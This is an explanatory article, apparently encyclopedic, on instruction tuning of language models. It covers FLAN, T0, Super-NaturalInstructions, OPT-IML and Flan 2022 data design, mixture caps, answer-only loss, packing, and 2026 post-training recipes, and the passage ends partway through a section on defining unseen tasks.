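# Instruction tuning of language models on many NLP tasks: generalisation to unseen tasks, and risk

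## What instruction tuning is and what was claimed for it

Instruction tuning trains language models to carry out tasks that a user describes in ordinary words. Developers take a model that already predicts text well and train it further on many natural language processing (NLP) tasks, such as translating text, summarising an article, or deciding whether a film review is favourable. Each training example pairs an instruction with its correct answer. In 2021, two research groups reported that models trained this way also got better at tasks outside their training set, which is a stronger result than improvement on the training tasks.

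### Base models and requests

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until those probabilities fit an enormous body of text. It does not favour a useful answer over any other likely continuation. A base model is one that has only been pretrained. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, started from the base model LaMDA-PT, which has 137 billion parameters and a pretraining set of 2.49 trillion tokens from web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia.

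Suppose a user gives a model the prompt, or input text, "Please translate this sentence to French: 'The dog runs.'" On the web, a line like this might well appear in a language exercise, followed by the next item, so a base model may continue with a request to translate "The cat sleeps." Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, describes the same behaviour when a model responds to one question with a string of related ones. An instruction-tuned model is far more likely to write "Le chien court" and stop.

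The base model may still be able to translate. One way to elicit a translation is to write a prompt containing a few English sentences, each followed by its French translation, and then a final English sentence without one. The most likely continuation is then a translation of that sentence. This is called few-shot testing, while testing a model with only an instruction is called zero-shot testing. The two methods differ only in the prompt, and neither changes the model's parameters.

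Wei and colleagues measured how much examples in the prompt matter. They scored English–French translation with BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how many word sequences a translation shares with a human reference. The base model, LaMDA-PT, scored 11.2 with no examples and 31.5 with five. After instruction tuning that left out every translation dataset, it scored 32.9 with no examples, so tuning helped about as much as the five examples did. Tuning helped less for English–Romanian, where the base model scored 22.9 with five examples and the tuned model scored 16.7 with none. The base model could probably have scored somewhat higher without examples, since the researchers used prompts that others had optimised for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and did not look for better ones.

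Fine-tuning is the general name for continuing a pretrained model's training on a smaller, chosen dataset. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning of a particular kind. If x is an instruction and y₁, …, y_T are the tokens of its correct answer, training lowers the quantity

−Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

which is small when the model gives each token of the answer a high probability. Pretraining lowers the same sort of quantity over ordinary documents. The mathematics therefore hardly changes between the two stages. What changes is the text, which now consists of requests followed by what the requester wanted.

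### From multitask learning to FLAN and T0

Multitask learning, which trains one model on several tasks at once, is much older than large language models, and researchers had long known that it can improve performance. It needs a shared format, because a sentiment classifier returns a label and a translator returns a sentence. Models such as T5 made a shared format easy to achieve by using text as both input and output for every task. UnifiedQA, from 2020, rewrote 20 question-answering datasets in a single layout of question, lettered options and context. Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021) point out in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* that a model trained on one fixed layout typically fails to generalise to new wordings, or to tasks that the layout cannot express.

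In 2021, Mishra and colleagues published Natural Instructions, a collection that replaced the fixed layout with prose instructions. They took the directions that the creators of nine datasets had written for their paid annotators and turned them into 61 narrowly defined tasks, such as writing a question about a passage or writing a wrong answer to one. The prompts also contained solved examples, so the tests were few-shot. The model had only 140 million parameters but still improved on tasks it had not trained on.

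Two larger studies followed. In September 2021 Wei and colleagues at Google presented FLAN, the tuned version of LaMDA-PT. They rewrote 62 existing datasets as instructions and sorted them into twelve clusters by type of task, so that they could hold out a whole cluster for testing. In October Webson and colleagues, from many universities and companies, presented T0, built on an 11-billion-parameter version of T5. Both groups tested zero-shot and reported that their model matched or beat GPT-3 on most of the held-out datasets. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, somewhat more than FLAN and about 16 times as many as T0.

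GPT-3 did much worse without examples than with them, and Wei and colleagues wanted a model that could do a task when a user simply asked. Webson and colleagues hypothesised that pretraining is accidental multitask learning, and that this accounts for much of what a base model can do on request. Web text already contains tasks. For example, some pages consist entirely of trivia questions and answers, which makes them training data for question answering even though nobody labelled them as such. If so, explicit training on a large and varied set of tasks should produce the same ability more directly, and in a smaller model.

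T0's success is consistent with that hypothesis but does not establish it. A proper test would involve removing the accidental tasks from the pretraining text and checking whether zero-shot ability fell, which the T0 experiments did not do. The result fits equally well with a simpler explanation, that the model gains its abilities in pretraining, by whatever means, and tuning teaches it to treat a prompt as a request. Webson and colleagues take no position on why instructions help. They claim only that prompts are a natural format for multitask training and that such training generalises to tasks left out of it.

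### Neighbouring methods

Post-training covers everything that developers do to a model after pretraining, and instruction tuning on NLP tasks is one such method. The most similar method is supervised training on chat conversations, which minimises the same quantity on quite different data. An NLP dataset has one short correct answer per item, produced for a benchmark or a research project. A chat dataset has open-ended requests from users, or imitations of them, with long replies, each one of many that would have been possible. It can also be very small. In the LIMA experiment, as Hanada recounts, researchers tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, compared with roughly a million pairs for FLAN. They supposed that nearly all of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining and that a little data is enough to bring it out. Hanada calls both FLAN and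 LIMA "instruction fine-tuning", as many people now do, so readers have to check which kind of data the term refers to.

Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a judgement about which is better, so it does not need a correct answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model r on these pairs. For a prompt x with preferred response y and rejected response y′, they minimise −log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, so that the preferred response scores higher. Then they train the language model to produce responses with high reward. OpenAI trained InstructGPT with supervised tuning and then RLHF. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model.

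Reinforcement learning also works without preferences if a program can check the result. Developers give the model a mathematics problem or a coding task, let it write its own solutions, and reward those that pass the check. Each step of supervised tuning, including instruction tuning, moves the parameters in the direction that makes a given answer more probable. Hanada shows that the simplest form of reinforcement learning takes the same step for an answer the model itself has generated, multiplied by the reward. Reinforcement learning can therefore strengthen answers that no dataset contains, instead of only imitating answers that somebody supplied.

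### The method in 2026

Current models go through several of these stages. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data are public, goes through supervised tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). The FLAN data still supply about 4% of the supervised prompts for Olmo 3 Instruct, the version for everyday conversation.

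| Supervised data for Olmo 3 Instruct | Prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles and other checkable reasoning | 470,454 | 21.9% |
| Chat and precise instruction following | 446,371 | 20.7% |
| Coding | 328,614 | 15.3% |
| Mathematics | 269,937 | 12.5% |
| Tool use | 227,579 | 10.6% |
| Safety | 110,295 | 5.1% |
| Science | 103,825 | 4.8% |
| Multilingual | 99,987 | 4.6% |
| FLAN | 89,981 | 4.2% |
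| Other | 5,069 | 0.2% |

FLAN's share is probably even smaller when counted in tokens, because answers to classic NLP tasks are short. Olmo 3 Think, the version that writes out long reasoning before it answers, has no FLAN data in its supervised stage, but 19,660 of the 200,000 prompts in its preference stage come from FLAN.

Ettinger and colleagues tested datasets one at a time on an earlier model, adding each to a base mix of 100,000 examples. Adding FLAN raised the average score over eight benchmarks from 29.0 to 30.3, mostly because the score on a set of hard reasoning tasks rose from 29.5 to 35.0. Adding real user conversations raised the average slightly more, to 30.9. These gains are modest, and each addition also increased the amount of data, so they justify keeping FLAN in the mix but don't support a much stronger conclusion.

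Other open reports from 2026 show a similar pattern. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage recipe from Amazon that starts with nine million supervised examples, sorted into agent tasks (where the model uses software tools), chat, science, mathematics, code and coding agents. It has no category for classic NLP. The mix in *Motif 3* (2026) covers instruction following, reasoning, coding, knowledge and agent tasks. All of this evidence comes from developers who publish their recipes. Most developers publish few details or none, as Chang and colleagues complain, and the mixtures behind the leading commercial models could be different.

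Developers also disagree about what the supervised stage is for. Chang and colleagues think it builds broad capability, which reinforcement learning then refines. *ZGCM-1* (2026) gives it the smaller role of establishing the model's modes of response, and credits reinforcement learning with the gains in mathematics and code. Even instruction following no longer depends on supervised tuning alone. On IFEval, which tests whether a reply meets checkable constraints in the prompt, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think scored 77.9 after supervised tuning, 75.9 after DPO and 88.2 after reinforcement learning.

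The order of the stages is not settled either. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes models, the developers of Apertus 1.5 put reinforcement learning before DPO, and one version of Olmo 3 goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with no supervised stage. For three of the six models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), supervised tuning comes after reinforcement learning and uses data that other language models generated. The smallest model skips this stage.

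Some recent base models have already been trained on instruction data, which complicates comparisons with their tuned versions. Olmo 3 includes such data, FLAN among it, in the last part of base-model training, before post-training begins, and reports that this raised the base model's scores on every measure used. In 2021 the gap between LaMDA-PT and FLAN was a fair measure of what instruction tuning adds, but the gap between a recent base model and its finished version combines the effects of all the later training stages and misses the effect of any instruction data already used to train the base.

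### The two claims

Instruction tuning became famous for an empirical claim about cross-task generalisation, that training on many tasks improves performance on unseen tasks, meaning tasks that the researchers kept out of the tuning. The strength of this claim depends on what counts as unseen and what the improvement is measured against. A translation dataset may count as unseen because that dataset was left out, or only if every translation dataset was. An improvement may be large compared with the base model's zero-shot score but nearly vanish compared with its few-shot score, as the French figures showed.

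The other claim is that the resulting models add little risk. Researchers have tended to assume this more than argue for it. Wei and colleagues cite existing literature on the general dangers of language models and add two short remarks on tuning itself. There is some support for the assumption. The datasets were public, tuning FLAN took less than 2% as many training steps as pretraining, and if five examples can bring out an ability in the base model, anyone who could write those examples already had access to it.

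But the finding that makes the method attractive also counts against that reasoning. If tuning lets people use an ability simply by asking, it may do so for harmful requests as well as for translations, and for people who could not have written a good few-shot prompt. How much this matters depends on what the tuned model is compared with. It may be riskier than its own base model and still add little marginal risk, which is the risk beyond what existing models already make possible.

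## How to build the task collection and train on it

To instruction-tune a base model, developers rewrite existing datasets as instructions with answers, decide how often to sample from each one during training, and then run a fairly ordinary fine-tuning job. Most of the choices that affect the result concern the rewritten datasets, together called the task collection, and several groups have varied these choices one at a time to measure their effects.

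### From datasets to instructions

An NLP dataset is usually a table. In a film-review dataset, each row holds a review and a label, such as 1 for favourable and 0 for unfavourable. A template is a sentence pattern with slots that turns a row into an instruction and a target answer. For example, a template might combine the question "Is the sentiment of this movie review positive or negative?" with the review, and give "positive" as the target when the label is 1.

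For FLAN, Wei and colleagues wrote ten instruction templates by hand for each dataset and formatted each training example with one of them, chosen at random. The instructions were typically one sentence long. Up to three of the ten templates reversed the task, so that the model had to, for example, write a film review instead of judging one. For tasks with a fixed set of answers, the researchers also appended the permitted answers under the heading OPTIONS. Without this list, the model spreads the probability of an affirmative answer across many phrasings ("yes", "yeah", "that's right"), so "yes" gets only part of it.

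Webson and colleagues asked the research community to write the templates for T0. Thirty-six people from 24 institutions contributed, and at publication the pool held 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets, an average of 11.7 per dataset. Each prompt has an input template and a target template. For natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, an input template might read "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?" The target template uses the dataset's numerical label to pick an answer from the list yes, maybe, no. If the premise is "The dog is asleep", the hypothesis is "The dog is running" and the label stands for contradiction, the target is "no".

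The organisers imposed few rules. Prompts had to be grammatical and understandable to a fluent English speaker who had never seen the task. The organisers removed prompts that required the model to count or to answer with an option's number. Otherwise they encouraged variety, since nobody knew what made a prompt effective. They used reversed tasks, such as writing a document from its summary, only for training.

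An open call invites uneven work, and could even let in deliberately poisoned examples. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, also relied on volunteers, 88 of them, but gave them a stricter form to fill in and reviewed what they sent. The collection has 1,616 tasks in 55 languages. Some come from existing datasets, some from the intermediate steps of annotation projects, and some are artificial, like finding the longest palindrome in a string. Every task follows the same schema:

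- a definition, which states in full how to get from the input to the output (56.6 words on average, against 8.2 for a FLAN instruction);
- positive examples, which are inputs with correct outputs and a short explanation of each (2.8 per task on average);
- negative examples, which are inputs with wrong outputs and an explanation of what is wrong (2.4 per task).

An automatic test first checked each submission for missing fields, duplicate items and badly unbalanced labels. One or two other contributors then checked whether an average speaker of the language could solve the task from the instruction alone, usually in four to six rounds over several days. Finally, paid crowdworkers commented on the English tasks, and one of the researchers revised the definitions in response.

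At least for a 3-billion-parameter model, the definition and a couple of positive examples are the useful parts of the schema. Wang and colleagues tuned a model of this size on different combinations of the parts and tested it on unseen tasks in the same format. They used ROUGE-L, which measures from 0 to 100 how far an answer overlaps with the reference. The model scored 21.2 when the instruction was only the dataset's name and task category, 45.0 with the definition, and 54.3 with the definition and two positive examples. Adding two negative examples left the score at 54.3, and adding explanations as well lowered it to 52.6.

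In the same experiment, a model trained only on prompts with definitions scored 36.4 on prompts with only two examples, compared with 49.3 for a model trained on that format. The loss was larger in the other direction, where a model trained only on prompts with two examples scored 22.4 on prompts with only definitions, compared with 45.0 for the model trained on definitions. A model trained on both together came close to these best scores, with 42.1 on definitions and 49.0 on examples. Developers who don't know how people will prompt their model therefore have good reason to train on more than one format.

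### One item in four formats

Collections differ in format even where they contain the same dataset. *OPT-IML* (Iyer, Lin and colleagues, 2022) merges eight collections into a single collection of 1,991 tasks and shows one item as it appears in four of the eight. The item comes from COPA, a dataset of questions about which of two sentences is the more plausible cause or effect of a third. The premise is "The terrorist set off the bomb." and the alternatives are "The bomb exploded." and "The bomb was deactivated." In the table, {premise}, {first} and {second} stand for these three sentences. PromptSource is the pool of prompts behind T0.

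| Collection | What the model receives | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Super-NaturalInstructions | A definition of the task and of the input format, with the direction to answer "1" or "2"; then {premise} (1) {first} (2) {second} | 1 |
| PromptSource | Exercise: choose the most plausible alternative. {premise} so… – {first} – {second} | The bomb exploded. |
| FLAN | {premise} What is the effect? OPTIONS: – {first} – {second} | The bomb exploded. |
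| CrossFit | {premise} (A) {first} (B) {second} | The bomb exploded. |

Every row requires the same knowledge, but the correct output is a digit in one and a sentence in the others, and with CrossFit the model has to infer the task from the layout. A model can easily overfit to one such convention. When Wang and colleagues evaluated T0 on their own test tasks, it scored 32.3, barely above its base model's 30.2, and they suspect that the unfamiliar style of instruction was the cause.

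Iyer and colleagues took some precautions against this. They wrote a simple instruction for every task that lacked one, and inserted a cue such as "Answer:" or "Output:", picked at random from a small set, between the instruction and the answer. They also deleted every template that reversed its task, because filing a question-writing task under question answering would have blurred their task categories. Deleting these templates made their tests cleaner, but later evidence suggests it may have reduced performance somewhat.

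### Setting the mixture

Some datasets have a few hundred examples and others have hundreds of thousands. If training samples every example with equal probability, the largest datasets crowd out the rest. Developers therefore cap the weight of each dataset. If dataset i has nᵢ examples and the cap is K, the probability of drawing the next example from it is

min(nᵢ, K) / Σⱼ min(nⱼ, K).

Wei and colleagues set K to 3,000. They also kept at most 30,000 examples from each dataset, which limits how many distinct examples a large dataset supplies but does not change its weight. If a collection contains three datasets with 500,000, 10,000 and 1,000 examples, the first two each count as 3,000 and the third as 1,000, so their shares are 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7.

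| Examples in the dataset | Share without a cap | Share under FLAN's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 98% | 43% |
| 10,000 | 2% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 14% |

As a side effect, the rule draws each of the smallest dataset's 1,000 examples ten times as often as each of the 30,000 kept from the largest, because the two datasets get 1/7 and 3/7 of the draws. In a long training run, the model could start to memorise the smallest dataset's examples.

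T0's cap is much looser. Webson and colleagues treat a dataset with more than 500,000 examples as if it had 500,000 divided by its number of templates, and use the actual size of every other dataset. In the example above, the largest dataset has exactly 500,000 examples, so it would keep its 98% share. With one more example and ten templates, it would count as 50,000 and its share would drop to 82%. It is odd for a dataset to lose weight by growing. The division would make more sense as a cap on each template separately, so it is worth checking the released code before copying the rule.

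Iyer and colleagues tested how low the cap should be by tuning a 30-billion-parameter model for 4,000 steps under each of eight caps from 128 to 16,384, and once with practically no cap. On average, every cap beat having none, but below about 4,000 the exact value made little difference, and 128 did nearly as well as 4,096, the value they chose. Individual scores varied without a pattern. Zero-shot stereotype detection, for example, scored 60.2 with a cap of 256, 47.9 with 1,024 and 58.9 with 4,096. Wang and colleagues similarly found that performance on unseen tasks levelled off at only 64 training examples per task. These results suggest spending a fixed budget on more tasks instead of more examples of the same ones.

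Even with a cap on each dataset, a collection with many tasks can dominate the training mixture. In the pool that Iyer and colleagues assembled, 71% of the training examples would have come from Super-NaturalInstructions and 5% from FLAN, because Super-NaturalInstructions has far more tasks. That would have tied the model to one format. When they raised FLAN to 25% and PromptSource from 18% to 35%, the zero-shot score on held-out FLAN tasks rose from 79.2 to 91.2, but the five-example score on reasoning tasks fell from 23.4 to 18.4. Of the ten mixtures they tried, the one without the four small collections did worst on average.

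Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *The Flan Collection*, approached the same problem by leaving out one source at a time. Their collection, Flan 2022, combines the original FLAN data, the T0 pool and Super-NaturalInstructions with some reasoning, dialogue and programming data. They first gave all sources equal weight and tested on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, where the tuned model scored 47.3. Without the FLAN data it scored 45.7, and without the part of the T0 pool that FLAN lacks, 44.7. Removing any other source lowered the score by half a point or less. They then set the final weights partly from the ranking of sources in this test and partly from "practitioner's intuition", which brought the score to 48.1.

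There is no agreed way to weight the sources of tasks. Longpre and colleagues estimate that about 94% of the OPT-IML tasks are also in Flan 2022. Yet Flan 2022 gives 46% of its weight to the FLAN data (with some dialogue and programming added) and 28% to the T0 pool, while OPT-IML gives 20% to the FLAN data and 45% to the T0 pool.

### The loss and why it covers only the answer

Training lowers the quantity introduced earlier, now added up over the whole collection. If sᵢ is the source text of example i (the instruction with its input) and tᵢ₁, tᵢ₂, … are the tokens of its target answer, the loss is

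L = −Σᵢ Σⱼ log p(tᵢⱼ | sᵢ, tᵢ₁, …, tᵢ,ⱼ₋₁).

The source appears only to the right of the conditioning bar, so the loss has no terms for predicting its tokens. One reason to leave them out is that the user will supply the instruction, so the model never has to write one. The other is that the source can be much longer than the target. If the task is to name the topic of a 300-token news story in one token, a loss over the full text would have at least 300 terms for the story and only one for the topic, and most of each update would go into learning to write news. The source still affects the update, since every probability in the sum depends on it.

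A one-token answer shows what the loss rewards. Suppose the prompt asks whether a review is positive or negative and the target is "positive". The base model gives "positive" a probability of 0.2 and "negative" 0.1. The other 0.7 goes to continuations that are not answers at all, such as the start of another review. With natural logarithms the loss is −log 0.2, or about 1.61. Now suppose that tuning moves the whole 0.7 onto the two labels and keeps the ratio between them. "Positive" then has a probability of 2/3 and the loss is 0.41. Three quarters of the loss has gone, although the model judges the film exactly as it did before and has only learned to give an answer. Only the remainder requires better judgement. (In practice the target also includes a marker for the end of the text, and predicting this marker is how the model learns to stop.)

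Summing the loss over target tokens gives long answers more influence than short ones. A 100-token summary in which every token has a probability of 0.5 contributes 69.3 to the loss, 43 times as much as the one-token label above. Some researchers therefore divide each example's loss by the length of its answer, which reduces the summary's contribution to 0.69, less than half the label's. *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the loss this way. When a collection mixes classic NLP tasks with long chat replies, it helps to know which version the training software uses.

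It is still normal to compute the loss only on answers. In *ZGCM-1*, the 2026 recipe, the loss covers the model's reasoning, its replies and its calls to software tools, but not the user's messages or what the tools return. Iyer and colleagues, however, made training more stable by mixing ordinary pretraining documents into the tuning data and computing the loss on every token of those documents. Held-out performance improved as the share of these documents rose to 10%, then declined, and they settled on 5%.

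### Packing

NLP examples are mostly short, but the hardware processes sequences of a fixed length. Padding each example to that length would waste most of the computation, so developers pack several examples into one sequence, with a marker between them. FLAN, T0 and OPT-IML, the three studies from 2021 and 2022 that give training details here, all used packing.

A language model computes each token's representation by attention, which draws on the tokens before it. When examples are packed into one sequence, these include tokens from unrelated examples, so the model may use a weather report when answering a question about a film review. An attention mask, a table that records which tokens may draw on which, can prevent this. For an ordinary text the permitted entries form a triangle, because every token may draw on all earlier ones. Iyer and colleagues replaced this triangle with smaller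 ones, one per example, so that no token can draw on tokens from before the start of its own example. They report that training became more stable and the results improved.

If a sequence of 2,048 tokens holds eight examples of 256 tokens each, causal attention permits 2,098,176 connections without a mask between examples and 263,168 with one. Without the mask, 87% of the permitted connections would link tokens from unrelated examples.

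### Training settings and cost

| | FLAN | OPT-IML 30B | OPT-IML 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 137 billion | 30 billion | 175 billion |
| Steps | 30,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Tokens per step | 8,192 | 524,288 | 262,144 |
| Tokens in total | 0.25 billion | 2.1 billion | 2.1 billion |
| Learning rate | 0.00003 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| Hardware | 128 TPUv3 cores | 64 A100 GPUs | 128 A100 GPUs |
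| Time | about 60 hours | 19 hours | 72 hours |

FLAN's instruction tuning processed 0.25 billion tokens, about 0.01% of the pretraining set. The earlier figure of less than 2% of pretraining steps overstates the computation because the tuning steps were small. OPT-IML's tuning processed tokens equal to 0.6% of its pretraining budget.

Training settings do not carry over from one base model to another. T0's learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters, was 0.001, over 30 times FLAN's. Webson and colleagues chose it because it is standard for T5, the family T0 belongs to. Their batches were also far larger than FLAN's, with about a million input tokens each. Iyer and colleagues chose their settings by trying four learning rates and three batch sizes on validation tasks.

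Developers must also decide when to stop training. Wei and colleagues used the final checkpoint. Webson and colleagues saved several checkpoints and kept the one that did best on validation data from the training tasks. They did not use the held-out tasks to choose, because that would have let the test influence the model.

The supervised stage has since grown. The released version of ZGCM-1, a model with only 7 billion parameters, was trained for ten passes over 19.46 billion tokens of supervised data. A single pass has nine times as many tokens as OPT-IML's entire instruction tuning used. Much of the difference comes from longer answers, which now often include extended reasoning, while the answer to a classic NLP task is a word or a sentence.

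### Mixing zero-shot, few-shot and reasoning prompts

FLAN and T0 trained mainly on prompts with an instruction and no solved examples. Longpre and colleagues expected that adding few-shot prompts would improve few-shot results but worsen zero-shot ones, particularly in a small model. They also added chain-of-thought data, in which the target answer gives the reasoning before the conclusion. To see what each ingredient contributed, they tuned a 3-billion-parameter T5 model on the full recipe and then on versions with one ingredient missing. Neither MMLU nor BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks, was in the training data.

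| Test | Full recipe | No few-shot prompts | No chain-of-thought data | No reversed tasks | No balancing of sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks, zero-shot | 73.8 | 72.5 | 73.3 | 73.8 | 71.2 |
| Training tasks, few-shot | 74.8 | 62.2 | 73.2 | 74.1 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning tasks, zero-shot | 35.8 | 38.9 | 28.8 | 32.2 | 32.3 |
| Reasoning tasks, few-shot | 34.1 | 28.6 | 24.6 | 23.5 | 30.5 |
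| MMLU, zero-shot | 50.3 | 47.3 | 47.5 | 41.7 | 45.4 |
| MMLU, few-shot | 52.4 | 38.7 | 46.9 | 41.2 | 45.8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, zero-shot | 26.2 | 27.6 | 18.2 | 18.4 | 15.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, few-shot | 39.3 | 30.8 | 30.0 | 24.2 | 24.3 |

Mixing few-shot prompts into the training data mostly did not cause the expected trade-off between few-shot and zero-shot performance. It raised the few-shot MMLU score by 13.7 points and the zero-shot score by 3.0. Zero-shot results improved noticeably when only 5% of the training prompts were few-shot, and performance peaked somewhere between 10% and 90%, depending on the test. Longpre and colleagues conclude that mixed training gives better performance in all settings, but in their table, zero-shot scores on the reasoning tasks and BIG-Bench Hard were slightly higher without few-shot prompts. It is safer to conclude that mixing often helps and does little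 harm.

The column for reversed tasks is more surprising. Leaving them out made no difference to tasks the model had trained on but lowered the zero-shot MMLU score by 8.6 points, more than any other omission. It isn't obvious why writing a question to fit an answer should help a model with multiple-choice questions on law or medicine. Longpre and colleagues attribute the benefit to variety, though they had doubted that reversing tasks would still help in a collection that already had over a thousand. Their result is the reason to think that deleting such templates may have hurt OPT-IML.

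Balancing the sources raised zero-shot MMLU by 4.9 points here, while hand-set weights gained 0.8 points over equal weights in the comparison described earlier. The two comparisons start from different baselines, so it is unclear whether careful weighting helps a little or a lot.

When Iyer and colleagues added 14 reasoning datasets to the training of their larger model, its score on two held-out reasoning tasks rose from 12.2 to 31.6, and it also improved on several unrelated kinds of task. The overall gains were largest when reasoning data made up 1% of the training mix.

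Flan 2022 was also the best of the collections that Longpre and colleagues tried on the same base model. The model trained on it scored 50.3 on zero-shot MMLU, compared with 46.1 for the T0 pool, 41.4 for the original FLAN data and 35.6 for Super-NaturalInstructions. Longpre and colleagues attribute much of their lead over OPT-IML to varied formatting. Their templates vary the separators, whether the instruction comes before or after the solved examples, and whether the answer options are listed. But they ran no dedicated experiment on this, and OPT-IML also had a different base model.

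### From templates to model-written instructions

Hand-made templates are slow to produce, as the review rounds for Super-NaturalInstructions show. They can also only cover tasks that already have a dataset, and most of what people ask a chatbot to do had no benchmark. Because the tasks come from existing datasets, the answers tend to be short, which Wang and colleagues list among the weaknesses of their own collection.

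In December 2022 two projects, Self-Instruct and Unnatural Instructions, had language models write the data instead. The basic procedure is to show a model a few instructions, ask it for new ones, have it answer them, and discard malformed or repetitive output. The two collections were small for the time. In Longpre and colleagues' timeline, Self-Instruct has 82,000 examples and Unnatural Instructions 64,000, compared with 15 million for Flan 2022. But the two collections required little human labour, and the approach spread quickly. Alpaca, a set of 52,002 examples made this way, became a standard dataset for open models.

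*FineInstructions* (2026) returns to templates with a pipeline that derives them from users' questions and requests instead of from datasets. The pipeline matches each template with suitable pretraining documents, so most of the text in the resulting pairs still comes from people. A judge model then scores the pairs, and the pipeline keeps the best ones. The aim is to produce enough pairs to replace ordinary documents in pretraining.

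*It's All Training* (2026) goes further and omits the separate tuning stage. It trained a 600-million-parameter model on a fully synthetic pretraining corpus that included instructions and answer formats, and compared it with two otherwise identical models, one trained on Wikipedia and the other on educational web documents. Neither comparison model could produce valid multiple-choice answers without some instruction tuning. Even after tuning, both trailed by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 on open-ended ones, so format alone can't explain the gap. But the comparison models were weak. The Wikipedia model had read the same nine billion tokens about 17 times, and both models stayed at chance on MMLU. It is not yet known whether the result holds for larger models trained on better web data.

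A more common arrangement is to move the old task collections to an earlier stage. ZGCM-1 uses data derived from FLAN in the last part of base-model training, as plain text with the loss over every token. Its developers kept the tasks with short labels and rewrote some of the others as conversations. When Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data at this stage with the special markers that separate a user's turn from the model's, the base model began to write those markers into its answers. The scoring program could no longer read the answers, and the score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 49.43 to 0. With the same layout in ordinary characters, the score was 46.02. They removed the markers and introduced them only in the supervised stage.

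### How current recipes select their data

Models can now write almost any number of examples, so the difficulty is choosing among them. For Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues collected prompts from open datasets and had other models, mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, write the reasoning and answers. They used programs to check answers where possible. They generated up to 16 solutions to each of a large set of programming problems and kept those that passed tests written by GPT-4.1. For prompts with explicit constraints, they kept only replies that met them. They also filtered out examples with incomplete or repetitive reasoning, examples with unclear licences, and answers that mentioned other developers, since a model can easily copy the name of the model that wrote its training data.

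To choose the mixture, they added one category at a time to a base set, as they did for Olmo 3 Instruct. They kept any category that helped on at least one benchmark, and nearly all did. Replacing the code in the base set with code from one of Nvidia's collections cut the average over nine benchmarks from 39.2 to 34.5. Scores on both coding tests fell, but the score on a test of hard science questions rose by two points. The final mixture still contains 113,777 prompts from that collection. This method keeps the mixture broad, but it can't find the best proportions.

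The *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes a model small enough to run on a phone. Its developers start by mapping out what the model should be able to do. They sort examples into 1,511 narrow categories within six families, assign quotas, and generate new examples where the model is weak. These additions make up 116,600 of about 3.16 million examples, so most of the data still comes from open datasets.

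ZGCM-1's developers rely more on grading. Simple rules first remove broken examples, such as conversations with missing turns. A model calibrated against human ratings then scores the rest for educational value, logic, accuracy and safety, and sorts them into tiers. The final set has 4.9 million examples. In a controlled comparison, discarding about half of the candidates raised the average over six benchmarks from 67.78 to 68.83. The developers conclude that quality matters more than volume, but the whole gain came from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. It rose by 10.1 points, so the other five must have lost a combined 3.8 points. The comparison does show that about half the data could be dropped without lowering the average, which roughly halves the compute needed for training.

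Jiang and colleagues select examples to suit a particular model. For each example, they find the most similar other example in the dataset to use as a demonstration. The score is the model's length-averaged loss on the correct answer with the demonstration placed before the instruction, minus its loss with the instruction alone. A high score means that even a relevant demonstration did not help, which they take as a sign that the model lacks the skill and would gain from training on the example.

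Jiang and colleagues tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 on the top 1% of Alpaca, 520 examples, and it averaged 56.17 on four standard benchmarks, against 55.25 for the full 52,002. The top 10% averaged 57.36. On WizardLM, another model-written dataset, the top 1% beat the full dataset by only 0.4 points. A high score has other possible causes, though. The nearest neighbour may be irrelevant, which they accept because it favours unusual examples. The target answer may also be wrong, in which case a good demonstration would make it less likely. They also suggest that the full datasets contain harmful noise. If so, part of the advantage comes from leaving out bad examples, and a cleaner collection would gain less from the method.

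## How to decide which tasks count as unseen

HellaSwag is a dataset of short scenes, each with four possible endings, and the task is to pick the plausible one. T0 was not trained on HellaSwag and scored 33.65, where guessing would score 25. Webson and colleagues also trained a second version, T0+, which added the datasets OpenAI had used to test GPT-3, including HellaSwag. T0+ scored 85.79. Prompt wording explains some of the difference, since T0 scored 57.93 once the researchers removed the instruction from the prompt, but a gap of 28 points remains. Both models' scores are accurate, but only T0's measures cross-task generalisation. Every claim of generalisation depends on what the researchers left out of training, and studies differ considerably on how much to leave out.

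### Three levels of novelty

Iyer and colleagues designed the tests for OPT-IML to measure generalisation at three levels. Suppose a task collection includes film reviews with labels for favourable and unfavourable. From weakest to strictest, the levels are:

- **New examples of a trained task.** The model judges other film reviews from the same dataset, which the researchers kept back.
- **A new task from a trained category.** The model judges restaurant reviews from a different dataset, having trained on film reviews.
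- **A category wholly held out.** The collection contains no sentiment analysis of any kind, and the model has to judge reviews anyway.

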